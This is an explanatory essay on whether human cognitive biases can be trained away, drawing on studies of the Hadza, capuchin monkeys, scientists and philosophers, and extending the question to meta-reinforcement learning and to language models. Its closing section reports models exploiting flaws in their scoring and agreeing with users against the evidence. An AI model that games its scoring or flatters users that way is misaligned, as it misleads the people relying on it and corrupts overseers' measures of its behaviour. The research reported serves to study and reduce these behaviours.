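Retainment could explain anchoring. A number seen on a wheel of fortune leaves a trace in the brain, and an instruction to ignore the number can't remove that trace. Perception also responds more to relative differences than to absolute ones. That may be why people will go to more trouble to save 1 euro on a 5-euro purchase than 5 euros on a 1,000-euro purchase.

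In their later review of training studies, Korteling and colleagues add a second source of bias: habits, such as following the majority and deferring to authority, that helped hunter-gatherers survive in small groups but can mislead people today. They expect training to transfer poorly because it leaves both sources in place and often teaches only a trick for one kind of task. They would rather change the conditions in which people decide, for example with checklists or strict working methods.

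This explanation fits the poor record of transfer, but others do too, which makes poor transfer weak evidence that a default is inherited. People often fail to transfer things that nobody could have inherited. The players who learned to look at the far edge of the spider's web had picked up that strategy the same day, yet they didn't use it on most of their road trips. Korteling and colleagues themselves mention that many kinds of training often fail to transfer.

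Their theory also predicts that people should find it easier to suppress evolved habits than biases that follow from how nerve cells work. They count anchoring and hindsight bias among those that are harder to suppress, and errors in statistics and probability among the easier ones.

The results so far fit this only loosely. In the Hungarian course, comparing stories improved students' answers to statistical problems but had no detectable effect on anchoring. That may just be because a lesson can supply missing statistical rules, as Aczel and colleagues suggest. Anchoring can also be reduced, since the car experts who argued against the suggested price were much less affected by it. The training games don't help to decide the matter because, as Korteling and colleagues point out, the anchoring questions in two of those experiments agreed so poorly with one another that the results mean little.

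A bias that comes from the basic workings of the brain should appear in every society. Researchers have checked this for a few biases.

### Foragers who trade freely

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. In one experiment, people received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although people who could choose freely between the two split about evenly.

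In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014), Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues tested 91 adults among the Hadza, who live by hunting and gathering in northern Tanzania. The Hadza way of life may be the closest available to the one in which humans evolved. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could swap it for a different packet, then had the same choice with two lighters. The researchers assigned the items at random, so about half of the participants should have received the one they liked less. People with no special attachment to their possessions would therefore swap about half of the time.

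Some of the camps are near the village of Mangola, where 10 to 20 carloads of tourists arrived each week in the high season of 2010. The Hadza there sell bows and arrows to visitors and buy food in the village. Tourists rarely reach the other camps, because finding them can take days of driving off-road.

| Camps | People tested | Share of offers to swap that people accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
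| Isolated | 45 | 53% | 43 to 64% |
| Near Mangola | 46 | 25% | 16 to 34% |

The isolated Hadza showed no endowment effect, while those who met tourists showed a clear one. Apicella and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- Possessive people might have moved closer to the tourists. But when Apicella and colleagues compared camps on opposite sides of the lake, under 4% of social ties crossed from one side to the other, which suggests that few people had moved.
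- The isolated Hadza might have been less familiar with the goods. But lighters reach their camps more often than biscuits do, and people treated both alike.
- People might have kept an item because they were already holding it. But in a version where nobody held anything before choosing, the gap between the two groups was still 21 percentage points, compared with 32 when people did hold the item.

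The small number of camps is a bigger weakness. People in the same camp share their food and much of their lives, so 91 people from eight camps provide less information than 91 strangers would. When Apicella and colleagues adjusted for each camp's distance from the village, the gap stayed about the same size but became only marginally significant.

The cause of the effect near Mangola is also unclear, because people there had been exposed to selling, paid work, new goods and the behaviour of Westerners all at once. The isolated Hadza also have customs that may matter. For example, if someone has two knives, others will demand one. Apicella and colleagues accept that an inherited attachment to possessions might exist in such a society without showing. Their result counts against an endowment effect that appears in all circumstances, but people may still inherit a readiness to develop one.

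At the other extreme, experienced traders of sports cards didn't show the endowment effect in a study by the economist John List. Apicella and colleagues cite this study and conclude that the traders had learned to avoid the effect. Another possible explanation is that people who part with things easily are more likely to become traders. If the traders did learn, years of practice with their own money removed a bias that researchers have found even in young American children.

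### Monkeys with money

If another primate shares a human bias, both species may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, tested capuchin monkeys for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They taught the monkeys, whose ancestors separated from those of humans roughly 40 million years ago, to exchange metal discs for food.

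In the main experiments, five monkeys chose between two traders. Each trader showed some pieces of apple, then sometimes added or removed a piece before handing them over.

| Experiment | First trader | Second trader | Trades with the first trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| 2 | Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| 3 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

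When a trader gave either 1 or 2 pieces, the two amounts were equally likely. The first experiment shows that the monkeys could tell which trader gave more food. In the other two experiments, both traders gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one who never took anything away.

Chen and colleagues infer loss aversion by comparing the last two experiments. In the second, the first trader offered an even chance of a gain and the other an even chance of a loss. In the third, the first trader offered neither and the other a certain loss. If the monkeys gave gains and losses equal weight, half a gain plus half a loss would matter as much as one whole loss, and they should have favoured the first trader equally in both experiments. Their preference was stronger when the loss was certain, so losses seem to have counted for more. But the difference is only 8 points, and it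 was statistically significant for the five monkeys combined but not for any one of them.

The monkeys had never traded before, so Chen and colleagues argue that they couldn't have learned the bias in a market and that it may be innate. They add that this is far from definitive proof. The monkeys also had 6 to 13 sessions with each pair of traders before the researchers counted their choices, which gave them time to learn other things about the traders.

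One of those things may have been how long each trader took. Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008), in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and concluded that the capuchins in the earlier study had responded to differences in delay, not to losses. In that study's third experiment, the second trader had to remove a piece of apple before handing over the rest, while the first could hand over the food at once. It is less obvious how delay would explain the second experiment, where both traders changed their offers about half the time.

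In *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008) then tested whether the same five monkeys valued a treat more once they had it. They first found pairs of fruit and cereal treats that each monkey liked equally. A monkey that already had one of the treats demanded far more than the other treat before giving it up. They report that neither the time nor the effort of trading explained this, which answers the objection about delay for this task. But the evidence still comes from five animals in one laboratory colony.

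*Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of research on risky choices, describes a later capuchin experiment in which the monkeys took more risks when the traders presented the options as losses than when they presented them as gains. People show the same bias when they answer written questions about gambles. But when Silberberg's group put adult humans through exactly the same procedure as the monkeys, the humans didn't show it. The procedure may therefore measure something other than this bias, though the review suggests that the human participants may just have been bored or embarrassed.

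Other comparisons between species give mixed results, so a finding about one bias is a poor guide to the origin of another. In *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses*, two rhesus monkeys treated gains and losses differently, much as people do. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, monkeys tended to persist with a task because they had already put work into it. But four experiments in *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* found that capuchins, unlike people, don't come to prefer a food because it costs more.

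Laboratory monkeys show an endowment effect, but isolated Hadza hunter-gatherers don't. Apicella and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers had trained the monkeys to trade, and trading may bring out the effect in both monkeys and humans. Alternatively, both species may have inherited the effect, and the Hadza's customs may suppress it. In either case, genes alone don't determine whether the bias appears.

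Chen and colleagues expect innate biases to persist even when they are expensive and people get plenty of feedback, which would leave little for training to change. But List's card traders may be an exception, and the Hadza results suggest that surroundings can make a large difference, so inherited biases may still be changeable in practice.

Researchers have mostly not tried to train away the biases with the best evidence about their origin. That evidence, from the Hadza and the capuchins, concerns possessions, losses and gambles. Most of the training studies described earlier tested ways to reduce confirmation bias, anchoring, overconfidence, or errors like those in the Linda and base-rate problems.

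### The learned part of a default

Some of what goes into a trained default can't be inherited. In the base-rate problem, people say that a brave person is a fireman because they have learned the stereotype of firemen. Likewise, "ten cents" comes to mind in the bat-and-ball problem only for people who have learned about prices and subtraction.

People might inherit the tendency to rely on the description and ignore the numbers, or to accept any answer that comes easily, but even that could be learned. In everyday life, knowing what someone is like often helps, and people are rarely told that someone was picked at random from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. A child could learn from experience that descriptions are usually a good guide.

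The most successful short lessons, by Boissin and colleagues, changed the answer that one kind of problem brings to mind, but the gain didn't spread to other kinds. If people inherit a general readiness to trust easy answers, the lessons may have left it unchanged. The results therefore show that people can replace a particular default, which may be largely learned, but they provide much less evidence about any inherited tendency that governs when people stop to think.

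### Scientists under time pressure

Lessons of an hour or less may be too short to remove a default that people have had since childhood. A scientific education lasts for years and contradicts many childhood beliefs. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to those beliefs when people learn the scientific account.

In a study published in 2012, 150 college students received 200 statements about astronomy, evolution, genetics and other subjects. According to Scientific American, half of the statements fitted both science and early intuition, while science and intuition disagreed about the rest. For example, both agree that the moon orbits the earth, but they disagree about whether the earth orbits the sun, because it looks to a child as if the sun moves.

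Students were slower and less accurate on statements where science and intuition disagreed than on those where they agreed, which suggests that learning the scientific account had not erased the early belief. The errors alone could mean that some students had never learned the science properly. The slow correct answers are stronger evidence, because those students apparently knew the answer but needed longer to reach it.

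Later studies found the same pattern in high-school students and in subjects from chemistry to algebra. It also appears when adults judge what will float. They quickly see that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size, but they take longer when the wooden ball is large and the lead one is small, presumably because they still partly expect big things to sink.

Because college students are not experts, Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested professional scientists in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). They studied teleological explanations, which explain a thing by its purpose. Such explanations make sense for a hammer, but physical scientists reject them for nature. For example, the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, but it doesn't exist in order to protect anything.

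According to Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013), the participants were 80 scientists at research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT. One group judged explanations under time pressure and the other had no time limit. Live Science's *Even Scientists Unwittingly See Purpose in Nature* reports that scientists with enough time tended to reject the unjustified explanations, while those in a hurry accepted more of them.

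This looks more like overriding the default than replacing it, because a deadline should cause few errors in people whose first answer is already right. Some of the scientists, when rushed, may also have read "in order to" loosely, as meaning only that the ozone layer has a useful effect.

A follow-up study casts doubt on how much of the correction comes from scientific training. The Psychologist reports that academics in the humanities also accepted more purpose-based explanations under time pressure. They accepted fewer than college students did, and no more than the physical scientists. So any long education may help people reject such explanations, or people who tend to reject them may be more likely to become academics. The study didn't test the same people before and after their training, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

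### Philosophers and the order of questions

Philosophers practise examining their own intuitions, which might give them more control over those intuitions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 with several hundred professional philosophers, along with other academics and people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of moral cases in different orders.

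One pair comes from the trolley problem. In one case, a person can save five people by turning a runaway vehicle onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse, but those who consider pushing first tend to judge turning the vehicle more harshly than those who consider turning it first.

The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, although they had presumably thought about such principles before.

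In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects in philosophers. This time they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but the delay didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue, or had held a stable opinion on it before the study, were affected as much as the rest. Philosophers were also no less influenced than other academics by whether the same outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost.

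These results are more discouraging than Kelemen's, because the scientists mostly answered correctly when they had time, but order influenced the philosophers even after a pause. However, the philosophers had less chance to learn. A card trader can lose money on a bad swap, while a philosopher swayed by the order of two examples will probably never find out. Philosophical training also isn't designed to prevent order effects. The studies show that general practice in careful reasoning doesn't remove this bias, but they leave open whether practice aimed at it would.

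### Why survival doesn't prove inheritance

In a statement quoted by Live Science, Kelemen said that scientific training "cannot erase a tenacious early-emerging human tendency to find purpose in nature", and that minds may be naturally more suited to religion than to science. The results from scientists under time pressure support the first claim, at least for the training they had received. The second claim goes beyond this evidence, because a belief can survive years of education without being inborn.

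Children don't need to inherit the belief that the sun goes round the earth, since they can watch the sun cross the sky every day and feel no movement under their feet. Yet the belief still slows adults down decades after they have learned better. Learned habits can last in the same way. Someone who grew up in Britain and moved to France may still look the wrong way before crossing a road, especially in a hurry.

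Evidence from other cultures can help, but it has a similar weakness. Rottman (2017) reasons that if people are naturally inclined to see purpose everywhere, the inclination should also appear in China, where religious and philosophical traditions are very different. Finding it there would make Western religion a less likely source. It wouldn't rule out learning, because children in every society grow up among tools made for a purpose and could extend that idea of purpose to rivers and clouds.

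Early beliefs may also survive because people keep using them. Some psychologists think that learning science usually adds a new explanation to the old one, and that people keep both because each is useful in different situations. For example, an astronomer planning to watch the sunset still thinks of the sun as going down, and so regularly uses the belief that scientific education was meant to replace.

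## What human training results can say about other agents

People may find their habits of thinking hard to change because natural selection shaped those habits by a criterion other than people's own aims. If so, other agents with a similar history should have the same difficulty. The full argument runs as follows:

1. An outer optimizer set people's rules for when to think further.
2. Training usually adds narrow corrections and leaves those rules in place.
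3. Other agents whose rules came from an outer optimizer will respond to training as people do.
4. Such agents will therefore struggle to re-learn their own deliberation policies.

### How well the premises hold up

Natural selection plausibly set people's rules for when to think, but the best evidence on inherited biases concerns possessions and losses, not the decision to check an answer. People also learn habits of thinking from parents, schools and employers. A school that rewards quick answers could count as an outer optimizer, though a student who learned one habit there could presumably have learned another.

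There is more evidence that training produces narrow corrections. The short explanations that improved answers to base-rate problems didn't improve answers to Linda-type problems, and practice with one group of diseases didn't protect doctors from misleading cases in another. There are exceptions, such as the course after which Chicago police officers used force less often.

It is harder to tell whether training changes the deliberation policy, because most experiments counted right answers. Someone who starts checking more often but lacks the relevant mindware will still get the problem wrong, so their score won't show that their policy has changed. Ngai and Gilbert's reminder task came closer to measuring a policy. Training halved the error on that task, so at least one rule of this kind can change, if only within a single session.

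The step from people to other agents is the weakest part of the argument. Humans are a single case, and the argument works only if people are hard to retrain because of the outer optimizer. People also fail to transfer strategies they learned the same day, which suggests that the difficulty may have another cause.

### Hours of training, years of habit

The training may have been too short. A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, while the training games took about an hour and the short explanations took about five minutes.

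Long practice may change what people do without deliberating. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people with greater cognitive ability were more likely to give correct intuitive answers to reasoning problems. One interpretation is that practice had made analytical reasoning natural to them.

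But the studies of scientists and philosophers tested what people learn incidentally over a long career, and most studies of deliberate training were short. The weekly Chicago programme for teenage boys comes closest to training that is both deliberate and long, though it isn't clear whether the boys kept the habit of pausing. We don't know what effect years of training in when to think would have.

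### Is there one policy to re-learn?

The argument also depends on people having a single policy for when to deliberate. If a single tendency to overweight the effort of checking caused many biases, people with a stronger tendency should do worse on many kinds of problem, and scores on different biases should be positively correlated.

Different cognitive biases are only weakly correlated in people. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, measured seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and base-rate neglect, in 235 young adults. The correlations between biases were all below 0.25, so any two biases shared at most about 6% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, found no correlation above about 0.22 among eight biases in 157 students.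 In *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, ten biases measured in 3,346 people were also mostly unrelated.

Poor tests could produce weak correlations even if the biases had a common cause. A test's reliability, usually between 0 and 1, reflects how well its questions agree with one another, and it limits the correlation that researchers can observe:

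observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

In Berthet's first study, the reliability was 0.15 for framing (being swayed by whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses) and 0.35 for the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it). With reliabilities this low, even a perfect link between the two would have produced a measured correlation of only about 0.23. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people surveys covering 13 tasks and also found low consistency among the answers.

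But unreliable tests can't explain all of the results. Teovanović and colleagues used dozens of questions per bias on average and reached reliabilities above 0.70, so a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a true one of at most about 0.36. Berthet later raised the reliability of tests of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) to between 0.74 and 0.85. Among 104 people, the correlations between the three biases were still only −0.10, 0.06 and 0.08.

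Burgoyne and colleagues did find a common ability when they gave 331 people the card puzzle, Linda-type problems and two tests of base-rate neglect, though only some of the tests shared it. It correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence and 0.49 with attention control, which includes the ability to hold back an automatic response. However, Burgoyne and colleagues distinguish being able to override a response from being inclined to, and a deliberation policy is closer to an inclination.

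Other findings suggest that part of what people have in common is knowledge. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found a weak general factor that was mostly explained by skill with numbers and open-minded thinking. In *Individual differences in decision-making*, Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022) started with six decision-making tasks whose scores could reasonably be combined into one. When they added four bias tests, two factors fitted better, which they interpreted as missing mindware and misleading mindware. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* and concluded that nearly all research on this question, whatever its answer, has used too few tasks and some unreliable scores.

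These correlations also can't reveal a trait that everyone shares to the same degree. If natural selection gave everyone the same excessive reluctance to check their thinking, that reluctance would cause errors without making some people more biased than others. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against a general policy that varies a lot from person to person, but not against one that hardly varies.

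If people have many separate habits rather than a central policy, we would expect training to transfer narrowly. A trainer would still have to correct the habits one by one, but because they are separate, not because a central policy is hard to change.

### Learning by inherited standards

Re-learning could also be hard because people judge the results by inherited feelings of reward and effort. In the standard account of reward learning, the brain chemical dopamine signals how much better or worse a reward was than expected, and this signal changes the neural connections that led to the action. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) build on this account in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. If people inherit part of what counts as a reward, natural selection still influences what they learn as adults.

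In the earlier choice between options A and B, checking was worth 13 but seemed worth only 9 to the agent with the exaggerated charge, so it took A for 10. If the agent feels that charge every time it checks, it will learn from practice that checking is a mistake. A trainer could add a bonus of 2 for each check, so that checking seemed worth 11. Once the bonus stopped, the agent would go back to taking A, unless practice had brought the felt charge below 4.

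This conjecture might explain why some training fades. The dopamine account concerns rewards, and there is no direct evidence for extending it to an inherited penalty on mental effort. People also learn from money and exam marks, which were not part of the environment humans evolved in, and many changed their first answers after reading three problems with explanations. Inherited standards may limit learning by trial and error more than learning from a teacher.

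### A learner that another learner produced

Wang and colleagues show how a slow outer process can produce an agent that then learns quickly by itself. They trained an artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units, on a series of games with two levers:

1. Each lever pays out with its own probability, and the probabilities change from one game to the next.
2. The network receives its previous choice and reward as input, then picks a lever.
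3. A slow training procedure adjusts the network's connections so that it earns more.
4. After many games, the researchers freeze the connections and give the network new games.

The frozen network still learned, trying both levers and gradually settling on the better one about as efficiently as standard methods. Since its connections could no longer change, the learning must have happened in its activity, which carries information about recent choices and rewards. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one process of learning from rewards has produced another.

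The new process suits the games the network was trained on. In one version, the two levers' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a bad result on one lever was evidence that the other was better. A network trained on that version found the better lever faster. In another version, the network learned faster when the odds kept changing, as people do.

Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment that fits this proposal. Learning across sessions depended on changes in connections between nerve cells in part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

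A learner that fits familiar tasks so closely may do badly on unfamiliar ones. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested this with two systems, RL² and VariBAD, in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. For example, an agent learned to find goals in one quarter of a circle and then had to find them in another. In the scores below, 0 means no better than an untrained agent and 1 means as good as an agent trained on the new task from scratch.

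| New task | RL², frozen | RL², still updating | VariBAD, frozen | VariBAD, still updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find goals in a new direction | −0.49 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.91 |
| Same, with a reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Run at a new speed | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.99 |

With frozen connections, the agents could adapt within the range of their training but hardly at all outside it. Once the outer process restarted, they recovered much of their lost performance, except when rewards were hard to find. Another system, which always updates its connections, scored 0.80 on finding goals in a new direction but 0.00 when there was a reward only near the goal. It kept searching where it had found goals before, so it never reached a reward from which it could have learned to search elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that never checks option B never learns how useful checking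 is. A trainer can avoid this problem by making the agent explore, much as the planning tutor penalised people for moving without looking.

How much a frozen system can learn also depends on its earlier training. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that training on a narrow set of tasks does little to help a system learn entirely new behaviour, and recommends a broader set. Better designs also help. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new system adapted to tasks outside its training range during its first attempt, while some older methods did much worse.

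These results support a more limited version of the argument, that an agent can lack the means to re-learn a rule its fast learning relies on. But people differ from frozen networks because, in Wang and colleagues' theory, the slow outer process is learning during a lifetime, not evolution, and it continues in adults. Enough varied practice should be able to alter a person's deliberation policy if that policy depends on connections that experience can change, but practice may not be enough if it depends on an inherited reward signal.

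### Bias training in language models

An outside trainer can change an artificial agent's connections and rewards directly, which no teacher can do to a person. So an agent that can't relearn a policy on its own may still be easy for someone else to retrain. Language models allow a partial test of this. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers.

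Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning data of two models and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from 0 for overlapping groups to 1 for clearly separate groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028. Both scores are low, but a second pair of models showed the same pattern. The fine-tuning data wasn't meant to remove biases, so the result resembles the finding that general education leaves many human biases in place.

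Training against a bias does much more. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had the early model GPT-3.5 Turbo reason through ordinary questions. They then added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen answer was right, and trained the model to give its original reasoning despite the suggestion. The table shows how much more often misleading material led the model to a wrong answer. The "Are you sure?" and order rows instead show how often the model changed its answer.

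| Source of bias | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 3% | 86% |
| An earlier example has a wrong answer | 36% | 10% | 71% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 17% | 66% |
| The question comes with a flawed argument | 67% | 59% | 11% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 49% | 5% |
| Average of all eight untrained biases | 43% | 27% | 37% |

This transfer is wider than the short explanations achieved in people, though extra training on the model's own unbiased answers already reduced the biases not covered in training by 12%. Training with a single wording of the suggestion reduced them by only 20%, so varying the wording mattered. Chua and colleagues suggest that bias from the order of the options hardly fell because it involves no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore.

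Models can also learn to ignore hints they should use, much as people sometimes rely on base rates that don't apply. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem in its title. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that related methods made models exploit flaws in their scoring less often but agree with users more often. The increase in agreement was largest in models that had only been pretrained and nearly absent in fine-tuned ones.

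Instructions alone are as unreliable for models as warnings are for people. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instructions made three models much less likely to favour the first option in a list, but slightly lowered their accuracy on judgment problems such as anchoring. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that instructions only reduced a model's overreaction to recent information in forecasts, while fine-tuning left no measurable overreaction.

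Asking a model to think again can also make its answers worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), a model lost 9.5 points on average when told to correct itself, but after training in self-correction, its score rose when it did so. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises that psychologists use against prejudice, such as imagining someone who defies a stereotype. Training on the exercises helped modestly, but having the model use one to revise its first answer helped much more. Like "consider the opposite", the exercises worked best when someone prompted the model to use them, so it didn't have to decide for itself when to think again.

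Huang and colleagues also altered two models' internal activity, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32%. A change designed for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others, but random changes worked nearly as well. When the changes targeted judgment biases, one model lost 19 points on tests of its other abilities.

Trainers also need to know which way a model errs. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but on four of the five other biases they leaned the opposite way. A correction designed for people could make those errors worse.
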